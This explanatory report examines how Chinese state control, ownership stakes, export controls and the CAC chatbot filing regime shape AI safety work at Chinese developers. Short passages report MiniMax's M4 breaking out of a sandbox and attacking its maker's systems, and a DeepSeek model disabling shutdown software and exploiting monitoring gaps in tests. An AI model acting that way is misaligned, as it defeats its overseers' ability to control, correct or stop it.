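# How state control and limits on public debate shape AI safety work at Chinese developers

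## Chinese AI developers, their regulators and the meaning of "safety"

China's leading AI companies build models close to the most capable in the world. They work under a one-party state that vets their public products before launch, owns stakes in some of the companies and limits what people may say in public. Outside China, much of the worry about advanced AI concerns frontier risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Examples include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down an AI system. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much Chinese companies do about frontier risk, or whether state control leads them to do more or less. This is partly because of secrecy and partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Officials use it for anything from forbidden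 political content to an AI system that escapes human control.

### The companies

In 2026, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed model releases from nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* argues that private firms like these, not the state, drive Chinese AI development, contrary to the common picture of a central plan.

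Many of the nine publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company cannot recall weights once they are out, so safety testing can change the release only if it happens beforehand.

Four of the nine are internet giants that can fund AI from their other businesses. Alibaba earns most of its money from e-commerce and cloud computing. Developers around the world use its open-weight Qwen models, but it has kept some models closed. Lab leaders at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 attributed this to business reasons, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok, earns most of its money from advertising and keeps its flagship Doubao models closed. Tencent, which runs WeChat and a very large games business, has released some of its Hunyuan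 models openly. The search company Baidu long kept its Ernie models closed but had begun to publish the weights of some flagships by late 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

The other five are start-ups, of which DeepSeek is the most unusual. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, 2026). It publishes its model weights, and Graylin and colleagues judge that it has no conventional business model. The state now owns part of it.

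Z.ai and MiniMax both trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so their accounts are public. Li Jia reports in *Cloud Commercialisation Speeds Up* (2026) that Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models, earned 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from customers who pay to use its models over the internet. The share was 15.2% a year earlier, when most revenue came from installing models on clients' own machines. Shanghai-based MiniMax, which also releases open weights, earned 63.4% of its revenue from developers and businesses and the rest from consumer products such as its Hailuo AI service. Customers outside mainland China supplied 60.8% of the total, according to Bu Shuqing in *MiniMax's First-Half Revenue Jumps 283%* (2026), so the company has to satisfy foreign buyers as well as Beijing.

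Moonshot makes the open-weight Kimi models and sells subscriptions and developer access. StepFun, based in Shanghai, also publishes open-weight models, and it supplies phone and car makers.

### The state bodies

The most important regulator for these companies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a Party-state body that began by overseeing online content. It led rulemaking on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and, in 2023, generative AI. A public chatbot must go through the CAC's registration and safety assessment before launch. A national standards committee, TC260, writes the technical documents that set out what the assessment should contain.

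The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a different job, which is largely to make the industry grow. CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, tests AI models, organises company pledges and publishes some of this work. For example, ChinAI, a newsletter that summarises Chinese writing on AI for English readers, points to CAICT's safety benchmark for AI agents from the second quarter of 2026 in *Around the Horn (26th episode)*.

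Paul Triolo, who wrote the part on testing in Graylin and colleagues' account, considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable of China's state-backed laboratories at evaluating frontier models. It trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. But it is at once a developer, a government-supported institute, a commercial operation and a possible examiner of its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that a bad result would automatically affect a regulator's decision.

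Foreign observers have often looked for China's equivalent of the British AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models itself. The closest match by name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, and its listed telephone number and address both belong to Tsinghua University in Beijing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions, and found few signs of a domestic role.

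Several members, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, run their own tests. Some look for output that might damage China's national image, and others check whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Dividing the work among several institutions means the government does not have to choose a favourite, and Triolo considers it a sensible division of labour. The drawback is that no member appears to have the power to hold back a model because of frontier risk.

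### What *anquan* covers

Three examples give an idea of how far the word stretches.

One meaning of *anquan* is content control. It is a failure of *anquan* if a Chinese chatbot gives a disapproved answer about Taiwan or the Tiananmen protests. Specialised CAC teams have audited companies, focusing strongly on how their models handle politically sensitive questions, according to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

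Safety can also mean cybersecurity. In December 2026 MiniMax announced that its new model, M4, could find unknown flaws in widely used software and chain them together to break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test a model. M4 could also attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company then strengthened. MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. All of these claims come from MiniMax itself.

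The word "safety" also covers loss of control. In October 2026, a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. But during long tasks, the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

Chinese firms do safety work if "safety" refers to content, since no company can lawfully offer a public chatbot in China without doing some. But the same company may do no safety work on biological weapons or loss of control. A team of fifty people working on *anquan* could all be working on how a chatbot answers political questions.

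Official texts are ambiguous in the same way. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and some readers abroad took this as a commitment on frontier risk. Singer and colleagues examined the documents that followed and found differing explanations of the phrase. The official explainer covered employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a senior official from Jiangsu Province, writing in the Party newspaper People's Daily, mentioned frontier safety technology and the controllability of large models.

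People close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin at the 2026 Shanghai conference that the working definition of safety was still security and information control. Graylin reports that companies generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, give little attention to chemical and biological misuse, and rarely treat loss of control as a priority. Triolo, who attended the same event, was more optimistic and thought the official meaning of safety was starting to widen. Their accounts differ partly because Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was mostly describing research institutes. Both rest on a few days of panels and private conversations. Graylin's account of company priorities is already out of date for at least one developer. Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a risk policy that, as Ma reports, lists loss of control as one of its four concerns,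 along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation.

### Policy since 2017

The Carnegie Endowment researchers divide the Chinese state's control of AI companies since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 the government wanted rapid growth and regulated lightly, with the science ministry in the lead and the CAC on the margins. In the crackdown that followed, regulators halted Ant Group's stock-market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote the first binding rules on algorithms. A third, looser period began after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, at a time when the economy was weak. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that generative AI companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which no developer could have done, but after scholars and companies objected, it issued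 a softer version in July. The fourth period began in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model that matched leading American systems and restored officials' confidence. The researchers argue that the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. That fits the first three periods, but technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together in those years, so it is impossible to tell from them which mattered more. Since 2025 the two have moved in opposite directions. Throughout, the state has mostly sought to control information. Catastrophic risk became a serious topic in Chinese policy discussion only around 2023, largely through scientists with international connections.

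### Reading an absence of evidence

If a Chinese company releases a powerful model and nobody abroad can find any safety results for it, the company may not have done any safety work. It may also have done the work and kept the results to itself, or shown them only to officials. Or it may have published them, perhaps in Chinese and somewhere few foreigners look.

Commentators tend to conflate these cases, though their consequences differ. If nobody tested the model, everyone who downloads it is taking an unknown risk. If the company tested it privately, the model may be safer than it appears, but outsiders can neither check the results nor learn from them. If the results are on a Chinese website, outsiders need only a translation. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for the great majority of the releases it examined, but a count of publications cannot show whether the companies ran tests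 in private, as China Economic Review notes they could have.

Foreign observers may also be paying too little attention. Four months after CnAISDA's launch, Singer and colleagues wrote that there was still little public reporting on it. To describe it, they conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Few people who comment on Chinese AI safety do this kind of research.

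The political system gives rise to two opposed expectations. One is that state control displaces work on frontier risk, because developers have limited staff and computing time and devote them to content, which officials care about most. Graylin and colleagues report that developers already find the existing rules burdensome, which leaves little appetite for volunteering more. The Carnegie Endowment researchers add that companies once had fairly wide latitude to set their own frontier safety policies, but may hesitate to depart from unwritten norms as the Party pays them more attention.

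The opposing view is that a state with this much power can impose safety quickly once it decides to. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, explained that developers already had to register their models and assess them for safety. The assessments centred on social stability and data security, but regulators could add a question about biological weapons without a new law. Beijing also all but destroyed the private tutoring industry during the crackdown years, which suggests that it will accept large commercial losses when it wants something badly enough.

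Two years after Ng's talk, Graylin still found the authorities focused mainly on content, although Xi Jinping told the same conference that AI must remain under human control. This is evidence against any confident version of the second view, but it reveals little about how officials would respond to a serious accident or a much more capable model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written during the conference, sketched possible outcomes for such a model, ranging from release with minimal intervention to a staged system in which ministries get access first. MiniMax's handling of M4 somewhat resembles the staged system, since the company plans to offer the withheld capabilities to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions". An academic whom Ma quotes calls the recent round of restrictions "self-initiated". That may be true, but Chinese companies have good reason to practise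 anticipatory compliance, acting on what they expect officials to want before anyone asks, and outsiders can't distinguish this from free choice.

Other explanations have little to do with the Party. Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that American limits on chip exports leave them less computing power for safety testing. They have an interest in saying so, but the constraint is real. Financial pressure is another explanation. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, according to Li. A start-up losing money at that rate would be tempted to economise on safety under any government. A thin safety record at such a company is therefore weak evidence that state control caused it.

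## How the Party and the state direct AI companies

Chinese officials can direct an AI company by invoking a statute, voting the state's shares, calling managers in for a talk, or withholding money, computing power and export licences. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from older internet platforms such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and a method that officials used to police online video may work differently on a team that trains models. For AI start-ups, the best records concern ownership.

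### Party cells

A Party cell is a Communist Party organisation that Party members form inside a company. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) reports that the Company Law has provided for cells since 1993 and that a 2005 amendment made them mandatory. In practice, the duty applies once a firm employs three Party members, the threshold in the Party's constitution. A private company must let the cell operate, but the law does not give the cell a vote on business decisions.

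Private companies had 1.6 million Party cells in 2023, according to official figures. Von Carnap writes that on average more than 90% of companies in each sector have one, and that experts estimate close to 100% in technology. China has tens of millions of private companies, so the 90% can't refer to all of them. It presumably covers only firms large enough to need a cell, which would include all the leading AI developers.

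Party cells check that the company follows regulations, teach staff the Party line and watch for disloyalty. Some have more influence and can help a company get state capital or push executives towards a decision. Alibaba had 200 cells and more than 7,000 Party members in 2018, years before it released its Qwen models.

There is much less evidence about Party cells at the start-ups. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by a firm that traces Chinese corporate ownership, uses a list of fifty-two people who led Chinese AI in February 2025. It marks only seven as Party members: officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. A cell at a start-up would therefore usually deal with a founder who is not known to belong to the Party. The idea that such cells influence which risks DeepSeek or Moonshot tests for is an inference from the older platforms. The tasks von Carnap describes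 also concern the content side of *anquan* more than biological weapons or loss of control.

### Golden shares

A golden share, officially a "special management share", is a small state stake that carries special rights. A company's articles of association can give one shareholder the right to name a director or veto certain decisions, even if it holds only 1% and the other owners could normally outvote it. In 2021 a state-controlled entity bought 1% of a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and appointed one of its three directors.

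According to von Carnap, golden shares can also come with powers to censor content, or with access to publishing licences the company needs. The state usually holds the stake through an intermediary such as the China Internet Investment Fund, and the CAC typically exercises the rights, though the details are often unclear.

Von Carnap's confirmed cases of golden shares include subsidiaries of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as the social network Weibo and the video app Kuaishou. None of the five AI start-ups is among them. Some companies that build frontier models therefore have golden shares, but the state took them mainly to tighten its control over content and data. A state-appointed director at ByteDance could presumably ask how the company tests whether Doubao will help with cyberattacks, but outsiders don't know whether one ever has.

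DeepSeek has an arrangement that looks a little like a golden share. When it first took outside money, in June 2026, a national AI fund acquired 0.28% of the company and was reportedly the only outside investor to get a vote. But WireScreen mentions no veto or board seat, and without either, the fund could not block a decision with a 0.28% vote.

### State investment

State investors own much larger stakes elsewhere, though these stakes can be hard to see. Chinese companies file their shareholders' names with a public registry. WireScreen looks up who owns each shareholder and repeats this until it reaches a person or a public body, multiplying the percentages at each step. If a fund owns 10% of a start-up and a city finance bureau put up 30% of the fund's money, the bureau's stake in the start-up is 3%.

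Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen found eighteen government bodies that hold stakes indirectly, through the funds and partnerships on that list. The largest holder was the national social security fund, with 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau, with 2.7%. The city of Yangzhou had 1%.

The mix varies a great deal between the five start-ups. WireScreen traced these holdings in August 2026:

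| Company | Founder's or founders' stake | Government bodies | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28% | The state fund has the only outside vote |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1% | Eighteen bodies, all indirect |
| Z.ai | 30.2% | 4.9% | Tsinghua University has a further 3.5% |
| MiniMax | 22.7% | No figure given | The founder had 72.1% of votes at listing |
| StepFun | No current figure | No current figure | Shanghai state funds invested in January 2026 |

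Except for MiniMax, these figures describe the Chinese operating company, and a parent company registered abroad may have other owners. WireScreen also warns that ownership is not the same as control. An investor in a fund does not normally decide how the fund votes, and a pension fund and the city of Yangzhou do not obviously share a view on AI risk. But the 18.1% figure for Moonshot leaves out state enterprises and state-linked insurers that have also invested in it, so it may understate the state's stake.

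DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $16 billion) in a second funding round in the autumn, so earlier figures for the company are out of date. Thirty-one outside investors joined the partnership that holds the new shares and owns about 17.3% of the company, according to Zheng (2026), in *DeepSeek's Second Funding Round Lands*. Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested the most. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, and an entity under the state-backed broker Citic Securities made the next-largest investments, in equal amounts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

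State investors supplied about 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, compared with 2% in the first, according to figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* that Yang relayed in *Details of DeepSeek's Hundred-Billion-Yuan Funding* (2026). If everyone paid the same price, state investors from both rounds now own roughly 5% of the company, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, still has about two thirds.

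Investors in DeepSeek's second round, state-owned or not, have no votes. Liang also kept control of the company in the first round by leading it himself and putting in about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan (Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026)). In May 2026 the state-run China Daily had relayed reports that a state semiconductor fund was in talks to lead that round (Cheng's *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (2026)). It isn't known whether Liang turned the fund down or it lost interest.

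An investor without a vote may still have influence. Cheng reports that in May Moonshot took money from China Mobile and from state-backed funds in Beijing and Shanghai. A researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Cheng that such investors also bring computing power, data and, in China Mobile's case, potentially hundreds of millions of users. A start-up that depends on a shareholder for computing power has good reason to keep it happy. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that central and local governments are seeking stakes in start-ups. Companies with plans abroad often resist, since state ownership can deter foreign customers.

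### Intelligence law, summonses and travel

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. This applies to privately owned companies such as MiniMax as much as to state banks. Because of the secrecy clause, a lack of known cases at AI developers is only weak evidence that there are none. The law concerns help for intelligence agencies, so it is poorly suited to ordering safety tests. It might affect what happens to the results, for instance if a company discovered that its model could break into foreign software, but that is speculation.

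Regulators much more often summon a company for a formal interview and tell it what to fix to avoid a penalty. Officials held 1,998 such interviews in the first 500 days after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and 11,159 in 2024, according to von Carnap. These totals do not show how many concerned AI. Officials also remind executives of political limits in confidential "tea chats", which leave hardly any record.

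The best-known consequences all involve the older platforms. In 2018 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published a letter of self-criticism in which he admitted failures of content moderation and pledged loyalty to socialist values. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view for three months after criticising regulators in 2020. AI founders will remember both episodes, so a private conversation with officials may be enough to influence them. It is plausible that officials have such conversations with AI start-ups about frontier risk, but none has been documented.

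Some AI staff in China reportedly face limits on foreign travel. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. Both stories relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how widely the limits apply or who decided on those at DeepSeek. Staff who cannot travel can still publish papers, but researchers also learn a lot from workshops and informal conversations, and foreigners who want to meet Chinese staff in these ways may now have to go to China.

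### Acting before being asked

Officials do not need to give many orders if companies anticipate what the Party wants. The fullest recent account of this behaviour is *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026), a study from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Nye and Sun argue that Chinese technology firms now fit their business to the Party's goals before anyone tells them to.

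Their main example is DeepSeek. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, spent 1.2 billion yuan in 2019 and 2021 on about 10,000 advanced chips, before American export controls made them hard to get. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, ten months before a regulatory crackdown on funds like it. DeepSeek took no foreign venture capital. It then released its models under a very permissive licence, which no policy required. The government's annual work report did not promise direct support for open-source AI communities until March 2026.

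After the United States put Z.ai on an export blacklist in January 2025, the company rebuilt its training around Huawei's chips, in line with Beijing's wish for self-reliance. Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan of spending on cloud computing and AI a week after Xi Jinping met technology executives in February 2025.

Nye and Sun infer the motive from the companies' timing and their dependence on state support. The companies acted before the government explicitly told them to. Shanghai offers 6 billion yuan in vouchers for computing power, which can cover a company's entire rental bill, and Shenzhen gave nearly 200 million yuan in similar vouchers to more than forty firms. They argue that companies that want this support have to show that they share the state's priorities.

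The timing is weak evidence, because when a company acts first and the government endorses the result later, the government may be following the company. Nye and Sun write that the 2026 work report formalised a direction DeepSeek had already taken. Nearly everything on the list also has an ordinary business reason. A hedge fund that trades by algorithm has uses for fast chips. Alibaba had more demand for AI servers than it could meet. Z.ai had lost access to American technology, so it would have needed Chinese chips regardless of official policy. The study does not compare these firms with others that ignored official priorities, so it is hard to tell whether they were following those priorities or just making good business decisions.

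Nye and Sun say that alignment with Beijing's priorities is now the primary objective and profit follows. Graylin's report from Shanghai casts doubt on this. Practitioners there said that training frontier models still relies largely on Nvidia-class foreign hardware, which Chinese labs access through partners abroad. If pleasing Beijing came first, the labs would presumably use Huawei's slower chips. They seem to follow official priorities when the disadvantages are tolerable.

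The argument from dependence is stronger, and it matters for safety even though none of the study's examples involves safety testing. The voucher schemes favour fields such as chips, robotics and AI for science. A lab that wants subsidised computing power therefore has much more reason to propose a robotics project than a study of how models evade shutdown. That could change quickly if officials began rewarding safety work, because the same companies would be watching for the signal.

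### Controls on what leaves the country

The state's power is easiest to see when a company, a model or a technique is about to go abroad. In 2026 Chinese authorities blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders, even though Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Graylin mentions a report from July that Tencent was acquiring Manus for more than Meta had offered. Blocking Meta's purchase is an unusually clear case of the state overruling an AI company's owners, although it concerned ownership and did not directly involve the company's safety work.

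Reuters reported on 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on China's best AI models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank. According to a summary of the Reuters report by CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options went as far as barring the public release of some models.

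FDD sees the models' growing cyber capabilities as a motive and notes that Washington briefly restricted Anthropic's latest products in June because of their hacking ability. The Financial Times later reported talks on limiting transfers of training data and on keeping the West from buying Chinese start-ups (OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*). Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report, and neither the ministry nor the companies immediately responded, according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*.

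At that point nothing was settled. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Industry participants reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and drive away users abroad (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*). Meanwhile, lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that they felt no pressure to close their models. Graylin thought the labs might not yet know about the restriction under discussion, officials might disagree among themselves, or the restriction might be narrower than the headlines suggested.

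The draft that followed in October fits the third explanation best. The Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) already listed technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Officials have used the list for leverage before. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts that the ministry added personalised recommendation technology in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance. The addition gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

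On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding forty technologies, twenty-three of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. A ministry spokesperson said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and set out how the rules would apply, according to Xie and Huang (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Catalogue*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua:

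| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through papers or open-source releases | Not controlled |
| New open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Foreign use of a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Not controlled |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Other local deployment of a restricted model abroad | Licence |

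The catalogue is still a draft, but part of it already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, according to the ministry's answers in Phoenix's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026). Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, ChinaTechNews reported in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration can evidently be quick, and it gives the ministry advance notice of such exports.

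Most observers read the draft as a mild measure that also served as a warning. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said it was not the end of open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was letting open models flow abroad while making clear that it could stop them. In August, Webster had pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi's speech in Shanghai called for both openness and "security and controllability", and that the government had not decided how to balance the two. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* raises the possibility that later rules will treat models differently according to risk.

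### Publishing safety research under the draft

The October draft should change little for most safety research. Papers and code that are already public fall outside the controls, and a company that wants to release a new model-testing tool as open source would get an automatic licence. A table of test scores is hardly a technology, so the draft would be a weak reason for a Chinese developer not to publish results on whether its model resists shutdown or refuses to help with a biological weapon.

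Cybersecurity is a harder case. To find out whether a model can attack computer systems, testers have to get it to look for vulnerabilities and write working attacks, and the methods they develop may be close to technologies that the draft restricts or bans. A company could probably report that its model found forty unknown flaws, but publishing the software that made the model good at finding them might require a licence. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology could rule out some publications altogether. Some secrecy would be sensible even without these rules, since a good attack method is dangerous in any country.

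As the ministry explains it, the exemption covers technology that has "already" become public through papers, and new open-source releases get their own automatic licence. The ministry does not say how the rules treat a new paper that describes a restricted technique for the first time. The final text may settle this, but until then a cautious company lawyer could advise researchers to leave out details or delay publication, and outsiders could not tell whether the research had been withheld or never done.

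### Two readings of the same companies

Some foreign commentators treat Chinese AI companies as arms of the state. Others think that outsiders exaggerate the connection and that the companies are mostly private businesses coping with a demanding regulator. The evidence so far gives some support to both views. Beijing blocked the Manus sale and could have stopped open releases. But DeepSeek's founder has kept nearly all the votes in his company, and officials settled on a much milder export draft than the options reported in July.

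The companies may have helped bring that about. The commerce ministry says it consulted major firms beforehand and took their suggestions into account. The ministry would have reason to say this either way, but it fits the reported warnings from industry and the history of earlier AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to the Party's worries about online content and to a long process involving mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at the technology companies. Companies that help write the rules do more than carry out state orders, although they can argue only within limits that the Party sets.

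The size of the state's stake in a start-up seems a poor guide to what the company does about safety, though three companies are too few to settle the question. Government bodies have been traced to 18.1% of Moonshot's ownership, while WireScreen lists no government stake in MiniMax. Yet MiniMax recently limited the hacking abilities of its M4 model, and Concordia AI reported in October that Moonshot had done the same with Kimi. DeepSeek, where the state owns little and has little voting power, published its risk policy soon afterwards. All three may have been responding to the same official concern about cyberattacks, or to the fact that their models had become dangerous.

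Different parts of the state also have different priorities for AI companies. Graylin reports that Beijing assesses regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. City governments therefore try to attract AI companies with office space, computing resources and access to senior officials. A city that has invested in a start-up wants it to grow, and delaying a model for months of safety tests would not obviously help. The commerce ministry worries more about what foreigners might do with Chinese technology, and the CAC worries more about what chatbots tell Chinese users. Founders may hear different things from each of these bodies and have some choice about which to satisfy.

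Companies lose that room when the top leadership takes an interest, as happened to Jack Ma. But in most of the well-documented cases, the state stopped a company from doing something, such as listing its shares, selling itself to Meta or exporting an algorithm. There is much less evidence that officials have made AI developers do safety work they would otherwise have skipped. The main exception is the assessment that every public chatbot must pass before launch, which is mostly about content.

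## The safety tests companies must file with the state

The CAC's filing (*bei'an*, 备案) for public chatbots consists of registration and a safety assessment. Article 17 of the July 2023 generative AI rules requires this filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means most chatbots and image generators. Article 17 contains none of the figures that people usually quote about filings, such as 31 risks or 10,000 blocked terms.

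Those figures come from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. A compliance guide from Tech Jack Solutions classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But the standard's introduction states that it supports filing and testing, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk. Developers that now have to pass the tests, including DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, helped draft the standard.

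### Who has to file

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process, says the filing requirement covers public services whether offered through a chat window or a programming interface. Industry insiders suggested that regulators also apply it to some products meant only for businesses. Purely internal research is exempt. *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times report republished by The Star in 2026, says the 2023 rules require companies to apply the state's information controls only to output that the general public can see.

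How much a company has to file depends on what it does with the model. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that handles filings, says a company must complete the full filing if it trains its own model, runs an open-source model itself or changes a model's weights. A company that only calls an already filed Chinese model through an API can usually complete a simpler registration.

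The filing requirement may not cover open-weight releases. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive interface, a programming interface or something similar, and it isn't clear that uploading weights counts. According to ChinaTalk's analysis of the public registry, overseas operations also fall outside it. A developer that files its Chinese chatbot may therefore not have to file anything when people abroad download the same model.

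### What the company has to test

The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight concern "core socialist values" and include subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, extremism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

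The company then builds a list of blocked terms and three banks of test questions:

| Material | Minimum size | What it must cover | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked terms | 10,000 | The first 17 risks | None |
| General test questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | The first 17 risks | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | Topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups | At most 5% refused |

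The standard requires the blocked terms to cover only the 17 risks that concern socialist values and discrimination, though ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes them as covering all 31. A company must list at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks about socialist values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 of the 10,000 terms, and the company can choose the rest. It must update the list every week and the question banks every month.

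The tests include questions that a model must not refuse, because a chatbot could otherwise pass by declining to discuss China at all. A model fails if it refuses to talk about Chinese history or gives an unacceptable answer.

For the general test, people read the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn from the bank, and the company also checks at least 1,000 with software. A model passes if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable. The standard applies this threshold to the model's output before any filtering, so a company can't make a failing model pass by adding its list of blocked terms. Testing unfiltered output is useful for open-weight models because people who download the weights don't get the company's filter.

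The rules also cover training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean.

Companies seem to use far more test questions than they have to. The standard's three question banks must contain at least 3,000 questions in total, but companies use 20,000 to 70,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by ChinaTalk. Regulators may expect more than the text requires, or companies may be preparing for demands that regulators have not yet made. Each company writes its own questions and marks its model's answers, so the value of the results depends on the quality of the questions.

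### How officials review a filing

Bit Wise describes two procedures. The company first registers its algorithm. This step is largely a formality and dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Services offered to the public then go through a much harder "large model" filing. For this filing, the company submits a self-assessment report, its user agreement, its data labelling rules, its blocked terms and its test questions. According to ChinaTalk, the report alone is more than 100 pages long.

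The company also gives the provincial office of the CAC test accounts so officials can try the model before the public does. If the officials dislike what they find, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The provincial office then forwards the application to the central CAC, and the service appears on the public list only after final approval, according to WIRED's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.

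Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just pass on the paperwork, and some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations. Nobody has published the questions that officials or their contractors ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to focus on content. The interviews took place in spring 2024, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing.

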